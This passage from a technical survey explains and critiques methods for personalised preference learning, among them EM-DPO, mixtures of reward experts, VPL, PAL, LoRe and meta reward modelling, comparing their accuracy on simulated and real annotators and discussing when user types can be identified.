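They compared EM-DPO with three alternatives: a single DPO policy for all users, a separate policy for each true country, and a pipeline that clusters users by K-means and then runs DPO on each cluster. K-means groups points by distance, and here each point was the average embedding of the texts a user had preferred. For each country, the researchers scored each method's policy with the largest reward margin, the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers. The last two columns of the table are plain averages over the countries.

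| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Mean accuracy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.740 | 1.11 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.735 | 1.38 |
| K-means, then DPO | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.733 | 1.11 |
| One DPO policy | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.730 | 1.03 |

EM-DPO has the largest margin in every country, larger even than the policies trained on true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the countries. That explanation fits poorly with the simulation, in which all users from a country draw their answers from the same distribution. Longer training could also explain the larger margins, since five rounds of DPO can widen the gap between two answers without changing which one ranks higher.

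The methods differ little in accuracy. Even with perfect knowledge of the countries, accuracy is only one percentage point higher than with a single policy, and with EM-DPO it is half a point higher. The experiment's settings list 256 evaluation examples, and a sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of nearly 3 points on each accuracy. The comparison with K-means is also slightly uneven, because the K-means pipeline had two clusters and EM-DPO had four policies from which to pick the best. The scoring takes each user's country as known, so it doesn't show how often EM-DPO would send a new user to the right policy.

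### Starting points, the number of types and cost

EM improves on its starting point, so it can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. For example, two models might split the majority while a third blends two minorities. The worst start is to make all the models identical. Every user's responsibilities then equal the mixture weights, every model gets the same weighted data, and the models never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues write their algorithm with this start, using $K$ copies of the fine-tuned model and equal weights, so only random differences in training could separate the copies. In their experiments, they started from K-means clusters instead. They warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a saddle point, where the fit is locally flat but better solutions are nearby.

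They also propose taking the first guess from annotators' demographics or from another language model's judgement. Using demographics looks unpromising, given how little they helped Orlikowski and colleagues. A more common remedy is to run EM from several random starts and keep the run that makes the recorded choices most probable, which multiplies the computation.

Choosing $K$ is harder, because an extra type can always fit the training data at least as well. Developers therefore have to compare values of $K$ on held-out data. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a validation set with many choices from a small but varied group of users. When they tried this, accuracy showed no trend as $K$ changed, while the margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly after that, so they chose four. That matches the number of countries in the opinion polls, but they also chose four for their second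 dataset, in which they had simulated only three personalities. Rare types make the choice harder, because even a large improvement for 1% of users hardly changes the average over all users.

Using too many types may do less harm than using too few. In experiments on MiCRo, their mixture of reward models, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy suffered when $K$ was too small but stayed roughly stable as $K$ grew, because redundant models received little weight. However, extra models slowed the later step of learning when to use each one. They recommend removing models whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. This keeps the predictions good, but it also means that little can be inferred from $K$ about how many kinds of people there are.

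The memory and computation required depend mostly on how much of the model the developers duplicate for each type. In EM-DPO, memory grows in proportion to the number of types, and computation grows at least as fast, since more types may also need more rounds. A DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. If four separate policies each need a run in each of five rounds, training takes about five hours for a model that is small by current standards. MiCRo needs much less computation because it freezes a 3-billion-parameter reward model and trains only $K$ small linear layers (heads) on top of it. Shen and colleagues trained it in at most four hours on four A6000 GPUs, which are less powerful than H100s.

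### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

MiCRo also changes what the mixture weights mean. In EM-DPO, a weight is a share of the population. In MiCRo, a small network called a router reads the prompt $x$ and produces weights $f_k(x)$ for that prompt, so a question about tax law can lean on different heads from a request for a poem. The first stage of training minimises

$$-\log \sum_{k} f_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^{+}) - r_k(x,y^{-})\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_k f_k(x) \log f_k(x),$$

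averaged over comparisons, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The second term favours equal weights and is there to stop one head from taking over.

This formula has no variable for the user and sums over heads within each comparison, so the model does not use the link between one person's choices. In the 80/20 example, a user who picks the short answer five times out of five belongs to the minority with probability above 0.999, but any one of those choices alone gives a probability of only 0.65. MiCRo's heads have to specialise without this link, either because different prompts call for different criteria or because the heads learn different features of the responses.

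For training data, Shen and colleagues took HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They turned each kind of rating into comparisons, then pooled the comparisons without labelling the criterion behind each one. They did the same with RPR, a dataset in which the better response depends on a stated criterion such as scientific rigour or humour. The heads here represent something closer to standards of judgement than to groups of people.

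In the second stage, the researchers add a description of what the user wants to the prompt and retrain only the router, on about 50 examples per criterion. For each example they compute target weights

$$f_k \;\propto\; \omega_k\, p_k^{1/\tau},$$

where $\omega_k$ is the router's current weight for head $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the head gave to the recorded choice. This is the Hedge algorithm, a standard way of shifting weight towards whichever experts have predicted best. At $\tau = 1$, the target is the responsibility for a single comparison, so the step is a close relative of the E-step. But Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less. At 0.001, a head that gave the choice a probability of 80% gets about 290,000 times the weight of a head that gave it 79%, if they started level. In effect, each example votes for one head.

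Picking the best head for each criterion gives an average accuracy of 92% on RPR and 81% on HelpSteer2. The best head isn't known in advance, so MiCRo uses a router, which gives 82% and 78%. The RPR result is the 16-point lead over a single reward mentioned earlier. Most of that lead depends on where the training data came from. When trained on HelpSteer2 instead and tested on RPR, the single reward scored 77.5% and MiCRo 81.3%. With a large general-purpose dataset called preference-700K, the scores were 80.0% and 81.1%. Single rewards trained on these two datasets evidently made some use of the criterion in the prompt, whereas the one trained on RPR's pooled comparisons had learned from contradictory labels.

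It is also unclear how much the router adds over fixed weights. Shen and colleagues report 78.4% on RPR for a mixture with fixed weights, but their nine scores for that mixture trained on RPR are identical to their nine scores for one trained on HelpSteer2. Two independent training runs are very unlikely to agree to four decimal places on every criterion, so one set is probably a copying error.

The DPO counterpart, *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, has two versions. In Mix-DPO the weights are fixed numbers, and in MoE-DPO they come from a router that could also take information about the user. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, the usual name for a set of models with a router; the "experts" are the models.) Training is a variational form of EM, which means that it improves a lower bound on the probability of the data. As in MiCRo, the responsibilities belong to single comparisons:

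$$q_k = \frac{w_k(x)\,\sigma_k}{\sum_{\ell} w_\ell(x)\,\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the probability that expert $k$ gives to the recorded choice.

The experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019. In one, three automatic scoring functions labelled film reviews for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar, and Mix-DPO trained three heads on those labels. The average responsibilities started at one third each and ended between 0.31 and 0.35, so the heads had hardly specialised. The mixture scored higher than plain DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Fixing the weights at one third gave almost the same scores, so learning them contributed little. A second experiment mixed film reviews with book reviews. MoE-DPO raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734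 for books, but its router was first trained on labels showing whether each prompt was about films or books. Both sets of preference labels favoured positive reviews, so the data contained no disagreement over taste for the experts to capture.

### Making the experts differ

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experts represent anything. They trained an ordinary mixture of experts and MiCRo on questions from Reddit and measured how evenly the routers spread their weights, on a scale where 1 means perfectly evenly. The ordinary mixture scored 0.996 and MiCRo 1.000. The prompt had almost no effect on either router's weights, and the experts' judgements were strongly correlated. MiCRo's even weights are unsurprising, since its penalty pushes them towards equality.

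Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and added three terms to the training objective. The first rewards the router for concentrating on few experts for each prompt. The second rewards it for using all the experts equally often over a batch of prompts, so that it doesn't always rely on the same one. The third penalises correlation between the reward gaps that different experts assign to the same pairs. They call the result sparse MoE.

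The questions came from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), but the models were not given these labels. With five experts, sparse MoE recovered all four categories and assigned the sciences and the humanities to separate experts. The researchers measured purity as the share of the 50 prompts routed most strongly to each expert that came from the expert's main category. Purity was 84.8% for sparse MoE, 60.8% for the ordinary mixture and 50.3% for MiCRo. Each sparse expert was also 5.6 points more accurate in its own category than the average expert. However, sparse MoE's overall accuracy was 70.2%, lower than the ordinary mixture's 72.9% and a single reward's 70.7%. Wang and colleagues trace the lower accuracy to the two broadest categories, academic and professional, where the router often gave the most weight to an expert that was not the best for the question.

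The separation helped when they adapted the models to new preferences. They trained on preference-700K, froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 examples of each of seven RPR criteria, this time without stating the criterion in the prompt. Sparse MoE rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the ordinary mixture and MiCRo gained between 9 and 10 points and ended at about 53%. Five examples were enough for a gain of 14 points. The improvement was very uneven, with humour rising by 51 points and factual accuracy by 5. An ensemble of 20 reward models with adjustable weights gained only 6 points, so having many models is not enough if they all make similar judgements.

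In a follow-up test, the researchers trained policies with the adapted reward. A judge preferred these policies' responses to those of a policy trained with the unadapted reward by 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and by 52.0% to 44.5% on scientific rigour. These differences are much smaller than one would expect from the reward model's accuracy.

The experts still aren't preference types in the sense used so far. On preference-700K, their descriptions list kinds of request, including competition mathematics, summarising a text, and advice on personal or professional problems. Two people who make the same request get the same weights until someone retrains the router on their choices. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark that adapts models to individual simulated users, sparse MoE gained 2.5 points from such retraining, while the ordinary mixture and MiCRo each lost a little under 1 point.

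### Strength of preference

People can also agree on which response is better and differ in how much they care. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model this kind of variation. In DPO, the number $\beta$ determines how sharply choices respond to the difference $\Delta$ between the two responses' log-ratios, and it is the same for every comparison. MixDPO draws it from a distribution and learns that distribution along with the policy:

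$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\, \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\Big].$$

The researchers tried log-normal and gamma distributions, which allow only positive values, so the response with the larger log-ratio remains the more likely choice for every draw of $\beta$. The 80/20 chatbot would need a $\beta$ that is positive for 80% of users and negative for the other 20%, which MixDPO does not allow. Imai and colleagues say that they model differences in the strength of preferences, not their direction.

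Unlike most work on mixtures, theirs uses comparisons made by real people with different outlooks. On PRISM, GPT-4 Turbo preferred policies trained from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to the starting model 51% of the time with DPO, 60% with the log-normal version and 62% with the gamma version. Both versions also fitted the human choices better on average across demographic subgroups. Training took 2% to 10% longer. On HH-RLHF, the win rate rose by about 2 points with the log-normal version, but with the gamma version it fell from 69% to 58%, and from 72% to 55% with a Llama model. These drops are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the method does not reduce overall performance.

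They also propose using the spread of the learned $\beta$ to measure how much a dataset's annotators differ. The spread shrank quickly on HH-RLHF and stayed wider on PRISM, so they conclude that preferences in HH-RLHF are relatively uniform. But in the same dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues found a marked conflict between raters who judged helpfulness and those who judged harmlessness. Because $\beta$ measures strength, its spread can easily miss conflicts over which response is better, and a narrow spread is weak evidence that annotators agree.

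### Tests on real annotators

Recovering types from simulated users shows that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The researchers built the users drawn from national polls, for example, so that each belongs to exactly one type. HelpSteer2 contains real ratings, but MiCRo separates the criteria behind them rather than the people who gave them.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports a small test on 21 paid workers who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts, and who could each be identified across comparisons. The researchers used GPT-Neo-1.3B, another small model, to learn a vector for each worker. They then split the workers into two groups by those vectors and trained a reward model for each group. This is hard clustering, without the full EM loop. The two group models predicted held-out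 choices with accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for one model for all the workers.

The gain is at most about one percentage point, and all three models do little better than chance. Workers who judge summaries under the same instructions may have few lasting differences. It is just as possible that the reward model was too weak to learn what the workers agreed on, and so had little chance of detecting where they differed.

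## Placing each user in a shared preference space

A mixture of types cannot represent people whose preferences fall between the types. If a chatbot user picks the short answer three times out of four, a model with two opposite types treats that person as someone who prefers short answers and made one mistake or, less probably, as someone who prefers detailed answers and made three. But the person may only mildly prefer short answers. The alternative is to give each user a user vector, which is a point in a shared preference space, and to fit one reward model that takes the vector as an extra input.

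### Variational Preference Learning

The method that later researchers most often use for comparison comes from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) consists of two networks. The first, an encoder, takes a small set $C_u$ of comparisons by one user $u$ and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid C_u)$ over user vectors $z$. A wide distribution means that the user's position is still uncertain. The second network is a reward model $r(x,y,z)$, whose input includes a vector drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

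$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+},z) - r(x,y^{-},z)\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The outer average runs over users. The first term is the Bradley-Terry log-probability of a user's choice, and it rises when the vector helps to predict that choice. The second term penalises the encoder for moving a user's distribution away from a prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. Without this penalty, the encoder could place users anywhere in the space, and vectors between them might give meaningless rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, as in other variational methods.

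In the version for language models, a pre-trained model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then combines the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, and an attention layer pools the user's comparisons into one distribution. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues had to show the encoder each training pair four or eight times, with a different sample of the same user's other choices each time.

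To get a personalised policy, developers draw vectors from the prior and train one policy $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ to score well under each vector's reward. A new user then makes a few comparisons, the encoder computes a vector from them, and the policy takes that vector as input without retraining.

This policy training ran into trouble because the rewards for different vectors had very different scales. If a user's choices are perfectly consistent, a larger reward gap always fits them slightly better, so nothing in the data stops the gap from growing. Users with large rewards can then dominate the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the response beats a sampled alternative:

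$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

This is the Borda score again, computed for a single user, and it lies between 0 and 1 for every user. In a simulated maze, it produced better policies than the raw rewards did, while dividing by the average reward ruined the policies.

### Choosing what to ask

Because the encoder outputs a distribution, developers can calculate which questions would narrow it most. Poddar and colleagues draw many candidate sets of two to eight comparisons and run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set. They keep the set with the highest mutual information, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about $z$.

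For the chatbot with the 80/20 users, the uncertainty about a user's type is 0.72 bits before any question. Asking the user to choose between a detailed and a short answer removes 0.32 bits on average, while asking about two answers that both types rate alike removes nothing. In a control task, about two well-chosen questions worked as well as eight random ones, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text gives the saving as one half. The developers choose the questions once, after training, so every new user gets the same ones regardless of their earlier answers.

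### Results with simulated users

The control experiments used simulated robots and simulated users. In one, a robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places the user preferred. In another, it had to tidy a kitchen by material or by function, depending on the user. Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward and with both versions of distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a spread of rewards without accounting for which user is asking. Policies trained on the Bradley-Terry and DPL rewards settled on one goal or picked among the goals at random. VPL usually found the right goal, and in a maze task it did about as well as a method with access to the true rewards. It also still outperformed Bradley-Terry and DPL when the number of simulated users in the bowl task rose to 100.

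For language, they built two datasets. In Pets, two users agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. UltraFeedback-P uses real prompts and responses that GPT-4 had scored on several attributes, and each simulated user ranks responses by one attribute. UF-P-2 has two such users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has four. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

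| Method | Pets, cats against dogs (GPT-2) | UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | UF-P-2 (Llama2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 63.3 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| DPL | 70.6 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| VPL | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 76.4 |

The single reward scores low on UF-P-2 because the researchers removed every pair on which the two users agreed. On each remaining pair, a reward that ignores the user can be right about only one of them. When all the users share one attribute, VPL and the single reward are equally accurate, at about 77%. VPL still led after the researchers reversed a quarter of each test user's answers.

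The language experiments stop at the reward model, so they don't show whether a chatbot would behave differently for different users. The questions used to place each user came from a fixed list of 100 for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama, so the process was closer to a survey than to a conversation. In all the UltraFeedback experiments, the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the second term of the objective.

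### User vectors that do nothing

A reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, because some responses are better by almost anyone's standards. Early in training, when the user vectors are still mostly noise, the model may learn to ignore them. Making the vectors more informative then no longer improves its predictions, so the encoder minimizes its loss by outputting the prior for every user. This is posterior collapse, a well-known failure of variational models. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports it in VPL.

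They trained VPL on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three values of $\lambda$. On UF-P-4 it collapsed every time, meaning that no coordinate of the vector varied between users, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a single reward. On UF-P-2 it collapsed in both models at the smallest $\lambda$ but not at a value ten times larger, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Even where about 90% of the coordinates varied, VPL scored 62.4% and 62.7%, compared with 62.3% and 62.6% for the single reward, so a vector can evidently vary between users without helping to predict their preferences.

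These figures are hard to reconcile with VPL's original 25-point lead on UF-P-2. The two dataset versions probably differ, since the single reward scored about 50% on one and 62% on the other.

Kim and Kim's test for collapse is simple. They take a user's comparisons, reverse every choice, and run the encoder again. In a working encoder on the Pets data, the mean of the distribution changed sign and the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed encoder, neither changed. Their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds this pattern to the training objective as a penalty:

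$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\ell$ the logarithm of the variance and $\eta$ a weight. SPL also allows distributions that are not normal and lets the vector's influence on the reward vary between users. It never collapsed in their tests, and it took less than 2% more computing time than VPL.

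An encoder could satisfy the penalty by giving all real users one vector and all reversed users its negative, so accuracy is better evidence than a low penalty. In tests where all users were simulated, SPL reached 61.6% accuracy on UF-P-4 with the smaller model and 62.2% with the larger, between 4 and 5 points above a single reward. On UF-P-2 it gained only about 1 point.

### Ideal points and prototypes

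Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model that Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal somewhere in a space of options, and likes an option more the closer it lies to that ideal. PAL learns the space from data. Its first version defines the reward of user $i$ as

$$r_i(x,y) = -\big\|f(x,y) - f(a_i)\big\|^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1.$$

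All users share the map $f$ and the $K$ prototypes $p_k$. Only the weights $w_{ik}$ are specific to user $i$, who is modeled as a blend of the prototypes rather than a member of one. In the second version, PAL-B, the user's ideal also depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function $g_k(x)$ of the prompt $x$, and the reward is the inner product of $f(y)$ with $\sum_k w_{ik}\,g_k(x)$.

To place a new user, developers freeze the map and the prototypes and fit the weights to a few of that person's comparisons. With two prototypes, they fit a single number. A user who has not yet made any comparisons can start with the average weights of existing users.

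For a linear map, Chen and colleagues bound the extra error on new users. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the embeddings, $N$ the number of training users and $m$ the number of comparisons from the new user. The first term is the error in what users share, and it shrinks as more people contribute. The second is the error in placing this particular person. It depends on $K$, which may be 2, and not on $D$, which may be in the thousands.

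PAL was tested on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of paired summaries of Reddit posts. The main competing method, P-DPO, is a personalised form of DPO that treats all new users alike.

| Method | Accuracy, users seen in training | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, one vector per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, small | 79.5% | 74.7% |
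| PAL-B, large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Much of PAL's 36-point lead over P-DPO comes from having ten comparisons from each new user. The task was also very easy. Chen and colleagues used a version of the dataset in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter, so a single answer is enough, in principle, to tell which group a user belongs to. The result shows that PAL can detect a preference about style, but not whether it can detect differences in values or opinions.

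Chen and colleagues acknowledge that blending is also limited because a weighted average of prototypes always lies between them. If one prototype represents a preference for long summaries and the other a preference for short ones, no weights can describe a person who mainly wants humour, however many comparisons that person makes.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images. On the part of the test set that did not overlap with earlier training data, PAL-B predicted 70.0% of choices, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a much larger model trained on the same data. But PAL can beat the earlier models with just one prototype, and so without any personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect the strict instructions given to annotators removed most of the differences between them.

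### A few weights per user

PAL-B's reward is a weighted sum of $K$ shared reward functions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, make this the whole model and drop the prototypes' geometry:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y).$$

Recommendation systems have long used the same idea. They fill in a table of users and products by assuming that a few underlying factors explain it (that is, that the table has low rank). LoRe replaces the products with functions that can score any response. In the simplest version, developers keep an existing reward model fixed and train one new layer that outputs $B$ scores instead of the old layer's single score. They fit the basis rewards $R_b$ and all the users' weights together. For a new user, they fit only the weights, which again are non-negative and sum to 1. PReF, a method by Shenfeld and colleagues, also factorises the reward into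 shared parts and user weights.

Suppose LoRe has learned two basis rewards for the chatbot. The first rates the detailed answer 2 points above the short one, and the second rates it 2 points below. For a user with weight $w$ on the first, the gap is $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$. If a new user picks the short answer three times out of four, the best-fitting weight makes the probability of choosing the detailed answer one quarter, so $4w - 2 = -1.10$ and $w \approx 0.23$.

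For a different prompt with two new answers, the first basis reward scores answer A 3 points above the other answer, and the second scores it half a point below. The user's predicted gap is $0.23 \times 3 - 0.77 \times 0.5 \approx 0.29$, which gives a 57% chance of choosing A. The two-type mixture, which puts this user in the minority with probability 0.93, gives only a 42% chance. The mixture treats the user's one detailed choice as a mistake, while LoRe treats it as a sign of mixed tastes. Four comparisons are too few to determine which is right.

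Four comparisons are also too few to fit the weights reliably. If the user had picked the short answer all four times, $w$ would have gone to zero. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces meta reward modelling (MRM), which keeps the weighted sum but learns a good starting point for the weights. For each training user, the algorithm begins at shared weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step on a tenth of that user's comparisons. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths and uses the errors to improve both $w_0$ and the basis rewards. Training therefore mimics adapting to a new user from only a few comparisons. MRM also gives extra weight to users whose choices it predicts badly after the adjustment.

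### Reading choices from the prompt

A transformer can sometimes learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this ability to place users. The model receives a person's past comparisons, followed by a new pair, and predicts which of the two the person will choose.

Sun and colleagues analyse a transformer with one simplified attention layer. Let $d_j$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $j$, and let $c_j$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which response the user chose. The layer averages $c_j d_j$ over the comparisons and applies a fixed linear map to the result. They prove that its predictions for some users stay wrong even with unlimited comparisons, because the average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. With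 a single feature, a reward gap of 1 gives an average of 0.46, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. A linear map that correctly converts 0.46 to a gap of 1 will convert 0.96 to a gap of about 2.1 instead of 4.

The theorem covers only that layer, although the paper presents the result as a fundamental limit on learning from two-way choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a user picks one option over another indicates how strong the preference is, so ordinary logistic regression would recover the user's weights from enough varied comparisons.

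Their remedy is to record how long people take to decide. In a standard model from psychology, evidence for one option accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. In that model, the average of $c$ divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the reward gap, which a linear map can handle. Computing these averages requires several people of the same type to answer each question, which is hard to arrange when the aim is to place one new person.

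In a simulation with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of user from 69% to 88% but lowered it on familiar kinds from 93% to 91%. In a second experiment, which used the food choices of 42 real people, response times raised accuracy on held-out people from 63% to 71% when the prompt contained 16 examples. Neither experiment involved choosing between texts, and in a chat the time to decide would also depend on how long the answers take to read.

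### Directions from an anonymous crowd

All the methods so far require a record of which comparisons came from the same person, though not of who that person is. Many datasets have no such record. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in simulated driving and robotics. Their method, P3L, has four steps.

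1. An encoder, trained without preference labels, turns each recorded behaviour $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$.
2. For every comparison in the crowd's data, the algorithm subtracts the rejected behaviour's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The algorithm keeps each direction and its opposite.
3. A new user answers some questions. Direction $v_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp\big(\text{mean}_j \log \sigma(v_i^{\top} d_j)\big)$, where $d_j$ is the preferred vector minus the rejected one in the user's answer $j$.
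4. The weighted sum of the directions defines the user's reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

The second step makes little use of what the crowd preferred. PCA works with the product of each difference vector with itself, which is the same whichever behaviour won. The choices affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts and which opposed preferences push towards zero. The directions therefore mostly describe how the available behaviours differ rather than how people differ. This is why the method does not need user identities, but it also means that it will miss a preference that concerns a minor difference in behaviour.

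The formula in the third step averages over answers, whereas Bayes' rule would add them up, so a hundred consistent answers give no more certainty than one.

P3L predicted the choices of simulated users well. In a task with four goals for a robot arm to reach, the anonymous version scored 93.5%, compared with 54.7% for a single reward and 52.0% for VPL. When the researchers left one kind of user out of the training data and then placed such a user with 30 questions, it scored 94.3%. The paper also reports that VPL collapsed in some of the larger tasks. In those cases the encoder returned undefined numbers, whereas Kim and Kim describe a failure in which the vectors are ignored.

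In a simulated kitchen with four possible chores, the anonymous version predicted 72% of choices, but its policies did the chore the user wanted only 5% of the time. A version of P3L that was given information about which comparisons shared an annotator succeeded 66% of the time. A reward can rank recorded behaviours correctly and still be a poor guide for producing new ones. The language results all measure only the ranking, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

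### How the methods compare

The table lists what each method asks of a new user in its main experiments, and whether training requires comparisons grouped by annotator.

| Method | Answers from a new user | Grouped by annotator? | Meaning of the user's numbers | People in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 2 to 8 for UltraFeedback | Yes | None directly, though plots can show clusters | Simulated |
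| PAL | 10 to 20 for summaries | Yes | Shares of a few prototypes | Rule-based labels for summaries, real choices for images |
| MRM | About 3 conversations, or 50 pairs of summaries | Yes | Weights on two unnamed rewards | Real |
| In-context adaptation | 4 to 16, with response times | Yes, by type | None | Simulated, and 42 real people choosing food |
| P3L, anonymous version | 30 for unfamiliar users | No | Weights on directions in behaviour | Simulated |

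Prototypes and basis rewards seem easier to interpret than VPL's vectors because a developer can read the responses that each one scores highly. But they have no names, so the developer has to guess what each one represents.

Cai and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they ran several of the methods on real people's choices. They used 1,287 users from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, with about six conversations per user. They also used 40 annotators from Reddit TL;DR, with the annotators' actual choices rather than labels based on length. They trained on half the people and placed each of the others using a few of that person's choices. The table gives the average accuracy for these new users over 20 random splits. All the methods in the table use features from the same pre-trained reward model.

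| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |

PAL's accuracy on new users is 91.6% when the labels follow length. When the labels are people's own choices, its accuracy is 65.9%, lower than that of a single reward that ignores the user. VPL is no better than the single reward on either dataset, and LoRe is better on only one. MRM is the most accurate on both, but only by about one percentage point. With a newer pre-trained model, MRM's accuracy rises to 65.2% and 69.6%, but the other methods did not get this upgrade.

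Personalisation may explain little of even MRM's small lead. With only one basis reward, a positive user weight scales the scores without changing which response ranks first. Cai and colleagues report that adding a second basis reward improved results slightly and that adding more brought almost no further improvement.

They attribute the weak results of the other methods to scarce data. This is plausible for PRISM, since three conversations reveal little about a person. It is less convincing for Reddit TL;DR, where each training annotator supplied 100 pairs and each new one 50. The annotators there, and in Shashidhar and colleagues' small test on summaries, may have had few lasting differences.

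## What data are needed to recover types

Personalised methods may do poorly on real people because the people hardly differ, or because the data could not show how they differ. Whether data can show this is partly a mathematical question. Types are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would determine them uniquely, apart from their labels. Otherwise, different sets of types predict the same data, and no algorithm can use the data to tell which set is correct. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, 2026) point out that developers typically collect preference data without keeping annotators' identities. In effect, each person then supplies a single choice between two options, the least informative case.

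### One two-way choice per user

Suppose that rewards are linear, so that a user with weights $b$ gives a response the reward $b^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a list of the response's features. Half the users have weights $b$ and the other half have the opposite weights, $-b$. For any pair of responses, let $d$ be the difference between their features. Because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(b^\top d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-b^\top d) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

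Every pair splits evenly, whatever $b$ is. Chidambaram and colleagues use this argument to show that single two-way choices cannot identify the distribution of users' weights. Two camps that disagree about length would produce the same data as two camps that disagree about humour, or as a population with no preferences.

Opposing groups can cancel out even when they differ in size. In the 80/20 example, the 20% who want short answers offset an equal share of those who want detailed ones, so the data look the same as if 60% wanted detail and 40% were indifferent. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, a developer could not tell whether the chatbot has a dissatisfied minority or a large group of users who don't care.

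Single choices do reveal something about the average user. Ge and colleagues describe each user by a vector $\theta$ of length 1 and assume that the user always picks the response with the higher utility, which is linear in the features. Developers ask each person about one randomly chosen direction $q$ in feature space. If $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer the response on the $q$ side, then

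$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big],$$

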